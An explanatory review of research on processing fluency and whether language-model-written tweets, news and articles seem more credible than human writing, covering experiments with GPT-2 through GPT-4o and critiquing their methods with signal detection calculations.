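# Fluent machine-written text as a credibility cue for readers

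## How ease of reading can pass for truth

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write social media posts, news articles, summaries and answers to questions. Readers often find this text clearer than human writing, and in some experiments they have believed it more, even when it was false. Researchers trying to explain this draw on evidence, collected by psychologists since the 1970s, that people tend to believe what they can take in easily.

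Suppose a false post about a vaccine convinces more readers when a language model writes it than when a person does. The model may have put the same claim into smoother sentences. It may also have added a reason, a statistic or an example that the human writer left out. Telling these explanations apart requires separating a text's content (its claims, reasons and facts) from its wording (how it expresses them, including word choice, grammar, order and tone). *The Keats heuristic* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 1999) contains the sayings "Woes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies", which make the same claim, though only the first rhymes. A reader who finds the rhyming version more believable is responding to wording. If that version also included "as the history of wartime alliances shows", its content would differ too, and either the rhyme or the added reason could explain the rise in belief.

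We also need to distinguish felt ease from measured readability. Felt ease is how easy a text seems to the person reading it. Psychologists call this processing fluency, and *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a theoretical paper on aesthetic judgement, defines it as the subjective experience of ease or effort that accompanies mental work such as perceiving, recalling or deciding. Measured readability is how easy a text should be according to a formula based on sentence and word length. The Flesch Reading Ease score starts at 206.835, subtracts 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence, and then subtracts 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. Higher scores mean easier text. By this formula "Woes unite foes" scores about 91 and "Woes unite enemies" about 35, purely because "enemies" has three syllables, though few readers would feel a gap of that size. Flesch designed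 the formula for whole passages, so three words are an extreme case, but the problem is not limited to short texts, since shuffling the words of any sentence into nonsense leaves its score unchanged.

Credibility divides in a similar way into message credibility, which is how believable a reader finds the text, and source credibility, which is how competent and honest a reader takes the author to be. The two often rise and fall together, but a person can believe the weather report in a newspaper she otherwise distrusts. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggest that people would accept "Woes unite foes" more readily from an expert on conflict resolution than from an advertising copywriter. In that case, source credibility would raise the message credibility of identical words. Message credibility could also affect source credibility when a reader knows nothing about the author and has only the prose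 to judge by.

### From a smooth sentence to a belief

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, sets out the usual account of how ease of reading becomes belief. A reader gets through a sentence quickly and easily, perhaps because the print is clear, the message is simple, or she has met the claim before. She then notices the ease, which feels mildly pleasant. She can't tell from the feeling what caused it, so ease that comes from a clear font feels much like ease that comes from a coherent argument. How she interprets it depends on what she is asked. She takes it for familiarity if asked whether she has seen the sentence before, and for a sign of truth if asked whether the sentence is true.

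The account depends on people noticing how easy or hard reading feels much better than they notice why. Schwarz illustrates this with an experiment he and Song ran, in which people read instructions for an exercise routine. Those given a hard-to-read font expected the exercise itself to be harder.

Readers have some reason to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, because material is easier to process when it is coherent or fits what they already know. Schwarz lists five things people consider when they judge a claim: whether others believe it, whether it fits their other knowledge, whether it is coherent, whether evidence supports it, and whether its source is credible. A reader can check any of these deliberately, for example by looking up a survey to see how many people agree, or she can go by feel, in which case ease of reading favours acceptance on all five. Because source credibility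 is one of the five, a fluent paragraph could in principle make both the message and its source seem more credible.

Ease of reading can also make readers less watchful for errors. Song and Schwarz warned participants that some questions might have no correct answer, then asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. In the biblical story it was Noah, but 88% of participants missed the error and answered "two" when the question appeared in a plain black font, compared with 52% when it appeared in a grey script font. For false text, this effect may matter more than any direct effect of ease on how true a sentence seems, because it suggests that readers can know the fact that refutes a sentence and still fail to use it.

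If readers use the feeling of ease or difficulty as evidence about what a text says, they should stop relying on it once they trace it to an irrelevant cause. Schwarz cites experiments in which difficulty no longer affected readers' judgement of what a text described once they realised that the font was causing it. The link between ease and truth also seems to depend on experience, since *Reversing the Truth Effect* reports experiments that taught people to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

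Researchers usually change something that ought to make a sentence easier to process, record whether people believe it more, and infer that a feeling of ease links the two. That inference is the weak point. *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning* argues for treating the actual ease of processing, the experience of ease and the final judgement as three separate things. In its experiment, participants processed some material more fluently than the rest, but their judgements did not differ significantly. Either they did not feel the extra ease or they felt it and did not use it in their judgements, and the data could not show which. Many of the experiments on truth leave the same uncertainty.

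### Colour, rhyme and repetition

To isolate the effect of reading ease, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied the colour of the print and kept the content and wording the same. They had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half naming well-known cities and half obscure ones. On the white screen, blue and red print was easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue print was harder. The students judged the easy statements true significantly more often than chance, and the harder ones at a rate no different from chance. Print colour has no bearing on geography, so the difference is hard to explain unless ease of reading played some role. The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

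A saying's wording can affect how accurate readers think it is. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh collected 30 rhyming sayings that were unfamiliar to their pilot readers, and made two non-rhyming versions of each by replacing one rhyming word with a synonym. Sixty students each rated ten original sayings and twenty altered ones on nine-point scales for how comprehensible they were and how accurately they described human behaviour. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 for accuracy, against 5.15 and 5.33 for the two altered versions. When asked at the end, all 60 students said that rhyming sayings do not describe people more accurately than other sayings do.

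A gap of more than a point on a nine-point scale is large for such a small change, but it calls for caution because some of the replacements did more than remove a rhyme. "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners", which is awkward English, and "Variety prevents satiety" became "Variety prevents complacency", which arguably makes a different claim. The 20 pilot readers had reported no difference in meaning for any of the sayings, but changing a word can make a sentence awkward even if its meaning stays the same. This problem is much greater when a researcher tries to change the style of a whole article without changing its content.

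It is also unclear whether ease produced the effect. Students rated how easily they understood each saying, and the ratings hardly differed (7.06 for the rhyming versions, 6.83 and 7.11 for the others). So in 1999 McGlone and Tofighbakhsh proposed that people treat beauty as a sign of truth. A year later, in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), they suggested that rhyme makes a saying easier to process and that readers mistake this ease for conviction. An eye-tracking experiment with 54 readers of Dutch verse, reported by Blohm, Dera and Willems in *Rhyme as reason*, partly supports the later explanation. Readers saw more meaning in rhyming couplets than in versions without the rhyme, but rhyme did not speed up reading in general. When rhyme did shorten the time spent on the critical word, the couplet's gain in meaning tended to be larger, and this accounted for about a tenth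 of the variation. Ease seems to contribute to the rhyme effect, but probably only in a minor way.

In the 2000 experiments, when the experimenters warned participants to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, the advantage of the rhyming versions shrank. According to a Colby College course page, the instruction was to judge only the accuracy of the claim, and ratings of the rhyming sayings fell markedly. This fits Schwarz's account, in which a feeling loses its influence once people know where it comes from. The conditions favoured the warning, though, because the experimenters named the exact feature to ignore and a rhyme is easy to spot.

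Antimetabole, a less conspicuous device, has had much weaker effects. It repeats words in reverse order, as in "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get." Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues (2020) compared such sayings with reworded versions in four studies. People rated the antimetaboles as more accurate in three of them, with averages such as 6.28 against 6.08, while the other study found no reliable difference (5.04 against 5.00). The gap was less than a tenth of a standard deviation in all four. In the study that recorded response times, people responded about 10% faster to the antimetaboles but believed them barely more than the reworded versions.

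By far the largest body of evidence concerns repetition. Hasher and colleagues started this line of work in 1977 with an experiment that Schwarz retells. They asked people to rate 60 factual statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. People grew more confident in a statement each time it was repeated, whether it was true or false. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled the experiments that followed and measured the effect in two ways. Across 51 studies, a statement's rating rose by about 0.39 standard deviations from its first appearance to its second, and repeated statements were rated about 0.5 standard deviations higher than new ones in the same session.

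These averages were probably somewhat too high. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, gathered 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that small studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that null results have gone unpublished. An earlier review had found statistically significant results in 96% of studies on the subject, a higher rate than sampling error should allow. After correction for this bias, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means the average repeated statement is rated above about 64% of new ones. Results also varied widely between studies, and repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

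### From single sentences to machine-written text

Repetition has the strongest evidence of the three, but it is the least like reading a smoothly written post. Seeing a statement a second time can affect belief by routes other than ease. Ye and colleagues describe a rival explanation in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so that the statement seems to fit better with what the reader knows. Someone reading a machine-written post on a new topic has not seen its content before. The colour experiment isolates the feeling of ease much better, and its effect is about a third as large as the corrected effect of repetition.

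These experiments also leave open how ease changes judgement. Schwarz describes an experiment by Newman and colleagues in which a photograph of the singer Nick Cave made people more likely to accept the statement that he was alive, and also more likely to accept the statement that he was dead. The photograph gave no evidence either way and apparently just made the statement easier to imagine. Psychologists call a general readiness to answer "true" response bias. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, which models how quickly people reach their answers, finds that repetition increases response bias and also speeds up reading and the build-up of evidence for "true". If fluent prose has the same effect, it should make both true and false posts more believable.

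According to Schwarz, ease of reading influences people more when it varies from one item to the next than when everything they read is equally easy. Most of these experiments gave each person a mix of easy and hard items, much like a feed of polished and clumsy posts. The effect may be smaller for someone who reads only a chatbot's answers, because she has nothing to compare them with.

The biggest difference between these experiments and machine-written text is scale. Participants judged single sentences, usually on matters they knew little about, and the experimenters changed a colour, a word or the number of times a sentence was presented. A language model that rewrites a post can change sentence length, vocabulary, order, tone and the amount of detail in one pass, and may add new claims. Experiments on single sentences cannot show whether small effects of wording add up over several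 paragraphs or fade because a longer text gives readers more content to judge by.

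## Machine-written posts and headlines, true and false

*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) tested belief with tweets instead of trivia statements. The researchers asked 697 people to judge whether tweets were accurate or contained disinformation. Twitter users had written half of the tweets, and GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had written the other half. The answers date from October and November 2022, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT.

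The tweets covered 11 topics that attract false claims, among them vaccine safety, climate change, evolution, the flat Earth and the supposed link between 5G and COVID-19. For each topic, the researchers asked GPT-3 for ten true tweets and ten false ones, with prompts such as "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real". GPT-3 complied with 99 of 101 requests for a true tweet but only 80 of 102 requests for a false one. The researchers found the human tweets by searching Twitter for recent posts on the same topics. Two of them independently checked every tweet, counting it as false if any of its claims was wrong, and kept only tweets on which they agreed. The final set of 220 had five true and five false tweets by GPT-3, and as many by people, on each topic. Each respondent saw 11 of these, one per topic, as images with invented user names.

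Respondents correctly rejected 92% of the false tweets written by humans and 89% of those written by GPT-3. They correctly accepted 72% of the true human tweets and 84% of the true GPT-3 tweets. GPT-3 was therefore 3 percentage points better than humans at misleading people and 12 points better at informing them. Respondents also judged GPT-3's tweets faster, taking 20.4 seconds on average compared with 26.2 for the human tweets, although the tweets were similar in length.

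Suspicion about who wrote the tweets can't explain these differences. Respondents also judged whether each tweet came from a person or an AI, and they were about equally likely to attribute human and GPT-3 tweets to a person. They did so for 67% of the true human tweets, 66% of the true GPT-3 tweets, and 60% of the false tweets from each source.

### Readier to believe, or worse at judging?

A reader who accepts more false tweets may have become worse at telling true statements from false ones (discernment), or may just have become more inclined to answer "true" (response bias). The share of correct answers reflects both, so *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, uses signal detection theory to separate them.

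The theory assumes that every tweet gives the reader an impression of how true it is. True tweets give a stronger impression on average than false ones, but the bell curves for the two kinds of tweet overlap. The reader answers "true" whenever her impression passes some threshold. Her discernment, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her response bias, c, is how far her threshold lies above the midpoint between them. A positive c means she leans towards "false", and she says "true" more readily as c falls.

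Both can be calculated from two numbers. Let H be the share of true tweets that readers call true, and F the share of false tweets that they call true. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

For the human tweets, H is 0.72 and F is 0.08, because readers rejected 92% of the false ones. Their z values are 0.583 and −1.405, so d' is 0.583 + 1.405 = 1.99 and c is −(0.583 − 1.405)/2 = 0.41. The same steps for GPT-3's tweets give the second row.

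| Author of tweets | True tweets called true (H) | False tweets called true (F) | Discernment (d') | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1.99 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 2.22 | 0.12 |

Readers leaned towards answering "false" in both cases, but much less with GPT-3's tweets. They were no worse at telling which of those tweets were true and which were false.

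Readers probably used the same threshold for judging every tweet true, since the tweets came in random order and readers could not tell who had written them. If so, GPT-3's tweets seemed truer than the human ones, by about 0.41 standard deviations for the average true tweet and 0.18 for the average false one. We would expect both gains if ease of reading makes any statement more believable. Readers also spent 8.1 seconds less on GPT-3's true tweets than on the human ones, but only 3.4 seconds less on its false tweets. The larger gain in apparent truth therefore came with the larger time saving, but with only two pairs of averages, this is only a hint.

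These calculations treat 697 people as if they were one reader, which can distort d'. Two readers could both have a d' of 2 even if one accepted half of the true tweets and 2% of the false ones, while the other accepted 98% of the true tweets and half of the false ones. Their averaged rates, about 74% and 26%, give a d' of only 1.28. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found a similar difference between readers in *Can Humans Tell?*, where participants rating news fragments fell into two groups, one that gave low trust to everything and one that gave high trust to everything. If human tweets divided such readers more sharply than GPT-3's did, the pooled d' for human tweets would be lower even if every individual judged both kinds equally well.

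Calculating d' for each person and then averaging would avoid this, but each person judged too few tweets. There were 11 per person across four types, so a typical respondent judged two or three of each. Many would have got all of them right, and d' can't be calculated from a perfect score because z(1) is infinite. Researchers often correct for this by adding 0.5 to the number of "true" answers and 1 to the number of tweets, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does for people guessing which of their teammates are AI. With this correction, a reader who judged three true and three false tweets perfectly would have rates of 0.875 and 0.125 and a d' of 2.30, barely above the pooled figure for GPT-3. Individual scores would be too coarse to help much. The rise in d' from 1.99 to 2.22 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3's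 tweets improved discernment. The evidence for a change in response bias is stronger, since readers accepted more of GPT-3's tweets whether they were true or false.

### The choice of human text

Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may write text that is easier to read and understand. Their experiment can't separate that possibility from differences in content, because the human and machine tweets made different claims. The human tweets came from random users, who may have left out context that a stranger would need. GPT-3 was prompted to explain why something was so, and a tweet that gives a reason differs in content from one that only asserts. The quicker judgements don't settle the matter either, since a simple or familiar claim takes less time to check however it is phrased. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, warns against concluding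 from this experiment that AI is more persuasive across all health topics. Spitale and colleagues propose a comparison with tweets from public health institutions, which presumably try harder to be clear than random users do.

Machine-written text has had a much smaller advantage over human-written news items than over random tweets. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. They chose eight real and eight false stories about the Russo-Ukrainian war and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a new version of each from its headline. Each respondent saw eight items, two for each combination of author (human or GPT-4o) and truth (real or false), and never saw both versions of one story. Respondents rated how real each item seemed on a four-point scale.

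As with the tweets, people believed the machine versions slightly more than the human ones, although Stefkovics and Gere had predicted the opposite. GPT-4o's items averaged 2.40 and the human ones 2.34. The difference between real items, which averaged 2.60, and false ones, which averaged 2.15, was over seven times as large. The machine advantage was about the same for real and false stories, so people were no worse at telling them apart, as with the tweets. In countries that do not border Russia or Ukraine, real items averaged 2.57 in the human version and 2.64 in the machine version, and false ones 2.14 and 2.19. The machine advantage was only about 0.08 standard deviations, much less than either of the gains for tweets, even allowing for the different way of measuring it.

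The survey had a huge number of respondents but very few stories. Each person saw two items of each kind, drawn from a pool of six or eight. (The article gives a total of 24 items, but eight real and eight false stories in two versions each would make 32.) The statistical model allows for differences between people and between countries, but not between stories. Its standard error of 0.01 therefore reflects how precisely the survey measured these stories, and is little guide to how other stories would fare. If the machine version gained half a point for just two of the sixteen stories and nothing for the rest, the average would still rise by 0.06, which is the entire difference.

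The machine and human versions also differed in more than wording. GPT-4o was instructed to elaborate on the headline and add detail, so its versions could contain claims that the human ones lacked. It was also instructed to generate a picture, while the human items carried a photograph from the original source or another human one. Local experts then translated the English items, so most respondents read a translator's wording rather than GPT-4o's. The added detail and the pictures would have survived translation better than any fluency in the English. The survey was therefore poorly suited to detecting any advantage GPT-4o gained from its prose.

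Machine-written falsehoods can also be less believable than human ones. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19, ten written by humans and ten by GPT-4. Participants wrongly judged 49.6% of the human statements accurate, but only 36.3% of GPT-4's. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average accuracy rating was about 20% lower for GPT-4's statements. Willingness to share, however, was about 12% for both kinds.

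The way the researchers chose the statements probably explains much of this. Six of the human statements came from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, and the other four from an earlier study of COVID-19 misinformation. Fact-checkers tend to take up claims that have already spread, so many of these falsehoods had already fooled people. The researchers gave GPT-4 only the instruction "Write an incorrect statement about COVID-19 and put it in quotation marks", without asking it to be convincing. It wrote, for example, that the virus spreads only in cold weather or places with low humidity, which most people could probably reject after three years of the pandemic. One human statement claimed that the US emergency management agency was proposing martial law to contain the virus, which is harder to rule out from memory. The statements were also too short for better prose to give GPT-4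 much advantage.

Bashardoust and colleagues suggest another reason their result differs from that of the tweet experiment. Ordinary users make grammatical mistakes, which readers may take as a sign that a post is false, whereas news is usually free of such mistakes whoever writes it. If so, GPT-3 had an advantage in the tweet experiment because it was compared with careless writers, and a model would not have that advantage over careful ones. This is plausible, but neither experiment tested it by adding or removing mistakes.

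Participants also judged GPT-4's statements about 0.6 seconds faster than the human ones, but believed GPT-4's less. In the tweet experiment, faster answers had gone with more belief. People also answer quickly when they recognise a falsehood, so response time is a poor measure of how easy a statement feels to read. Bashardoust and colleagues used no true statements, so we can't calculate discernment. GPT-4's falsehoods may have been easier to spot, or participants might have doubted true statements from GPT-4 as well.

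Giving human and machine authors the same brief removes some of these differences. Song, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, took this approach in a June 2023 study of 1,601 people in Spain and the UK. They used three false stories: that electric cars emit harmful radiation, that the COVID-19 vaccine created a new blood type, and that a change in the Cambridge Dictionary's definitions of "man" and "woman" led the British government to alter its citizen registry. For each story, human authors and ChatGPT wrote eight short texts to the same specifications. Each text supported the story, opposed it or was neutral, and some included a clickbait headline, a toxic phrase, or data and expert quotations.

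Song and colleagues conclude that authorship had no significant effect overall, but their separate analyses are less uniform. Where they examined clickbait and toxic language, ChatGPT's texts scored 0.35 points higher than human ones. Where they examined expert quotations, which only neutral texts could include, authorship made no significant difference, while the quotations themselves added 0.26 points. A toxic phrase cost human authors 0.30 points and cost ChatGPT nothing. Perhaps ChatGPT's insults were milder, in which case the two authors had met the same specification with different content. The specification fixed the topic, stance and main ingredients of each text but left every author free to choose the claims. (Experiments that match the arguments themselves control content more tightly.)

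In a more mixed collection of posts, human posts scored higher for trustworthiness than AI posts, whether the human posts were real or fake. For *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) had 785 people rate news items, social media posts and phishing messages from a pool of 8,925, with three to five people rating each one. The researchers calculated trustworthiness by taking how far people believed a post and subtracting how likely they thought it was that AI had made it. A post that looked machine-made would therefore lose points even if everyone believed it. The formula can't fully explain the result, because human posts also scored higher on a measure that added belief to willingness to share. But many of the posts included images, and people were much more receptive to AI text than to AI images, so unconvincing images may have outweighed any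 advantage from the AI text.

### Rewording the same false claim

Having a model reword an existing post comes much closer to changing the wording alone. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, starting from "CopyPasta", the practice of posting one message many times from different accounts. They took copied messages from two American disinformation campaigns, #StopTheSteal, which alleged fraud in the 2020 presidential election, and #Plandemic, which claimed that an elite was using COVID-19 for profit and power. They had GPT-3.5 reword each message ten times and called the results "AIPasta".

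GPT-3.5 had instructions to keep the meaning and approximate length, replace as many words as possible, reorder the parts and use informal, easy-to-read language. One original warned of "Thrombosis, Embolism, Stroke, Heart attack, blindness and death" from the vaccine. A reworded version listed blood clots, strokes, heart attacks, blindness and death. Across both campaigns, variety of vocabulary rose by 44% on average, while a computer measure of similarity in meaning fell by about 7%. The content changed somewhat, but far less than in the experiments where a model invented its own claims.

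In the experiment, 1,200 Americans each looked at posts on both campaigns. One group saw copied messages, another saw reworded ones, and a control group saw neither. In the first two groups, seven of every ten posts on a page came from the campaign. Participants then rated on a six-point scale how much they believed an exact claim from the posts, a related claim and the broader narrative.

Rewording made no significant difference to belief on any of the three measures. People who saw reworded posts rated the exact claim 0.11 points higher than people who saw copied ones (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.24), which is compatible with no effect or a small one, but not with a large one. On the other two measures, belief was slightly lower among people who saw reworded posts. Neither copied nor reworded posts significantly raised belief above the control group's level.

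This result is weaker evidence against the idea that smooth wording persuades than it first appears. The experiment compared seven identical posts with seven different ones, so it varied repetition as well as wording. Even a clumsy sentence is easy to read the seventh time, which could have cancelled any gain from clearer language. Participants also saw only one kind of message before judging a whole topic, whereas ease of reading affects belief most when easy and hard items appear together. Dash and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Belief in the exact claims was also low to begin with, at about 2.5 out of 6. A better test of wording would show each person one post, either original or reworded, and ask how much they believe it.

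Rewording might still help a campaign by making a claim look popular, since people consider whether others agree when they judge what is true. Participants who saw reworded posts estimated public agreement with the broad false claim 1.7 points higher than the control group did, a significant difference. Those who saw copied posts estimated it 1.2 points higher, which was not significant. But the difference of about half a point between the reworded and copied groups was not significant either (p = 0.49), so the experiment does not show that reworded posts create a stronger impression of agreement than copied ones.

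The results for sharing follow the same pattern. People who saw copied posts were less willing to share a campaign message than the control group, while reworded posts had no significant effect. However, the difference between the copied and reworded groups was not significant (p = 0.075). Dash and colleagues also found that reworded posts raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats. They had not planned that analysis, and its confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.603, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

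### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The newest model named in the experiments above is GPT-4o, and later studies of news text have also mostly used GPT-4o or older models. Loth and colleagues gathered 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people of text from six models, of which GPT-4o was again the newest. Participants rated how legitimate each news fragment seemed on a scale from 0 to 100, and the ratings of human and machine text overlapped almost completely. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), which uses the same kind of ratings, likewise reports no significant difference between the average ratings of human and machine text.

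These null results can't rule out a small machine advantage. Models wrote about 98% of the fragments that Loth and colleagues used, so the human average is based on very few texts, and an advantage of the size that Stefkovics and Gere found, 0.08 standard deviations, could easily go unnoticed. After about 30 fragments, participants also grew less accurate and chose "fake" more often. Tiredness alone can evidently shift response bias, so an experiment needs to mix human and machine texts evenly from beginning to end.

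*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports accuracy separately for true and false machine-written text, including text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Participants correctly judged 65.8% of the true items and 75.1% of the false ones. The formulas used for the tweets give a d' of about 1.08 and a c of about 0.14 for these rates. Discernment was about half what it was for GPT-3's tweets, while the lean towards "false" was almost the same. The tweets dealt with well-known myths such as the flat Earth, and news items are often harder to check from memory, so the lower discernment does not show that newer models have made readers worse judges.

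Machine text is not always the more readable, either. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) compares true news about South Africa with false news written by GPT-4o, and the true articles generally had higher readability scores. Because GPT-4o wrote all the false articles, the comparison can't separate the effect of authorship from that of truth. It does show that when people find machine text credible, we can't assume the text is more readable. South African participants were particularly good at recognising true news about their country but worse than others at identifying the machine-written fakes. They relied more on what they knew about the subject, while participants from elsewhere relied more on structure and style. If smooth wording misleads people, it should most mislead those who judge by style, but in this study those participants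 were better at spotting the fakes.

Other recent comparisons also favour machine-written text, but they don't clearly show that its wording is the reason. Jære's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, a report on research led by the linguist Silje Susanne Alvestad, describes a test in which Americans rated unlabelled disinformation. They found the AI texts more credible and more informative than the human ones, though not high in emotional appeal. The report gives neither the number of participants nor the model, so the finding is weak evidence for now. The AI texts often appealed to unnamed authorities, with phrases such as "according to researchers", which may have affected the ratings. Such phrases add a claim about evidence, so any trust they earn comes at least partly from content.

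Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) looked at style more directly in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*. They asked a cross-section of the British public to judge panellists' real answers to questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, along with answers from language models impersonating the same panellists. People found the impersonations more authentic and more relevant than the originals, and stylistic differences did not influence their judgements. An answer can seem authentic and still be false, so these ratings do not directly measure whether people believed what they read.

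## Articles and explanations that seem clearer but not always more trustworthy

Readers have more time to form separate opinions of an article than of a tweet, and they can find it clear without finding it honest. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) asked readers about such qualities separately. Readers found ChatGPT's articles clearer than human-written ones, but not more trustworthy.

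### Clearer encyclopedia articles

In July 2023, 606 English speakers each read four short encyclopedia articles, two written by humans and two by ChatGPT, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. The human versions were the openings of the Wikipedia pages, without links or references. For the machine versions, the researchers gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, only the title and asked for a dictionary article of about the same length. About a third of participants saw all four articles in a copy of ChatGPT's interface, another third saw them laid out like Wikipedia pages, and the rest saw plain text.

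After each article, participants answered two comprehension questions and rated how well eleven adjectives described the text, from 1 to 5. The researchers combined these ratings into four scores:

- competence (accurate, complete, knowledgeable)
- trustworthiness (honest, trustworthy, reliable)
- clarity (clear, understandable, not confusing)
- engagement (interesting, maintaining attention)

Machine articles scored higher than human ones on clarity (r = 0.26) and engagement (r = 0.13). By convention, an r of 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Participants also spent about 5% less time per word on the machine articles and made no more comprehension errors. Competence and trustworthiness scores did not differ significantly between human and machine articles, and the interface did not significantly affect any of the four scores.

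The median scores are a poor guide to these differences. The machine articles' median was 0.17 higher for both clarity (4.50 against 4.33) and trustworthiness (4.33 against 4.17). Each participant's score averaged six ratings, three adjectives for each of two articles, so 0.17 is the smallest possible difference between two scores. A median can move that far when only a few people change their ratings. The statistical test instead compared each participant's own scores for the two kinds of article, and it found no reliable difference in trustworthiness (p = 0.37).

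Trust in all the articles was high, which left machine text little room to improve on Wikipedia. This can only partly explain why machine text didn't score higher on trust, because readers rated the machine articles clearer than Wikipedia even though clarity scores were higher still.

Whether the machine articles were more credible depends on how credibility is defined. Huschens and colleagues treat clarity and engagement as measures of message credibility, and competence and trustworthiness as measures of source credibility. By these definitions, machine text had higher message credibility, as their discussion concludes, although their abstract reports similar levels of credibility. But a reader can find a text clear without believing it. Appelman and Sundar, whose work Huschens and colleagues drew on for their questionnaire, measure message credibility by asking how accurate, authentic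 and believable a text is. The experiment used only "accurate" from this list and counted it towards competence, which did not differ. If message credibility means how believable a text is, the experiment found no sign of a machine advantage.

The study also doesn't show whether clear prose helps people believe falsehoods. The researchers checked ChatGPT's articles and found no major errors, so participants who trusted the articles were right to. As in the tweet experiment, the model also selected which facts to include, and these may have been simpler than the ones in Wikipedia's articles.

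### Believable news that is no easier to read

Readers can also believe news stories that are visibly flawed. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) describe three experiments they ran in 2019 with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In one, the model continued a *New York Times* report about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized. Participants were largely unable to tell machine stories from human ones, and reading the stories did little to change their views on policy.

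The researchers had picked the most convincing stories for that experiment by hand, discarding those with obvious errors or digressions, according to the paper's *Appendix* (2020). Yet they kept one that gave "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Kreps and McCain report in a Brookings commentary, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, that readers could identify grammatical or factual errors in a story and still conclude that it was authentic and believable.

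Newer models write far more smoothly than GPT-2, but it is less certain that this makes their news more believable. Participants in the study by Loth and colleagues rated human and machine news about equally legitimate. They also rated who had written each fragment, on a separate scale from 0 (certainly a machine) to 1 (certainly a person). The distinction matters because a machine can reword a true story, and a reader who suspects a machine wrote it may still believe it. The average authorship ratings for the six models, which ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that anyone can download, lay between 0.44 and 0.55 and did not differ significantly. Nearly all the fragments came from models, so this comparison between models is more reliable than the one between models and people.

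Participants who said they were more familiar with fake news judged legitimacy more accurately (r = 0.29). That may mean knowledge helps people ignore how well a text is written, though people who are good at the task may also describe themselves as more familiar with fake news. Loth and colleagues did not ask participants how clear the fragments were, so participants may have noticed that some were better written and ignored it, or may not have noticed.

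The South African study, *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, measured readability as well as credibility. Its 89 participants rated ten true news articles and ten false ones written by GPT-4o on a scale from 1 ("definitely fake") to 5 ("definitely true"). They found the false articles slightly more credible, rating them 3.37 on average and the true ones 3.27. The false articles were also slightly harder to read by the Flesch Reading Ease formula, scoring 31.4 compared with 33.7 for the true ones. This difference in readability is trivial, since adding about two words to every sentence would produce it.

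GPT-4o wrote all the false articles and none of the true ones, so the false articles' slightly higher ratings may come from plausible inventions rather than GPT-4o's wording. The false articles also contained a good deal of truth, because GPT-4o made them by rewriting the true ones. In the published example, a police commissioner accuses senior officials of working with a criminal syndicate. GPT-4o kept the accusation and added unnamed insiders who attributed it to a personal grudge, so a reader who rated the article as probably true was right about much of it.

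The 33 participants from other countries looked better than the 56 South Africans at spotting the fakes, but they gave lower ratings to the true articles as well. The figures in the study imply these averages:

| Participants | False articles (GPT-4o) | True articles (human) | False minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.49 | 3.41 | 0.08 |
| Other nationalities | 3.19 | 2.92 | 0.27 |

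The foreigners therefore seemed good at spotting fakes only because of response bias. If anything, they were worse at telling true articles from false ones, since they preferred the false ones by a wider margin.

The foreigners' greater reliance on style may have hurt them, since they cited writing quality somewhat more often when they misjudged an article (26.9%) than when they judged it correctly (22.1%). They cited logical coherence less often when they were wrong (11.7%) than when they were right (20.0%). This is suggestive, but people are often wrong about what influences them, as were the students who denied that rhyme makes a saying more accurate. The foreigners also knew less about South Africa, which could explain both their reliance on style and their poorer discernment.

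### Answers in a public figure's name

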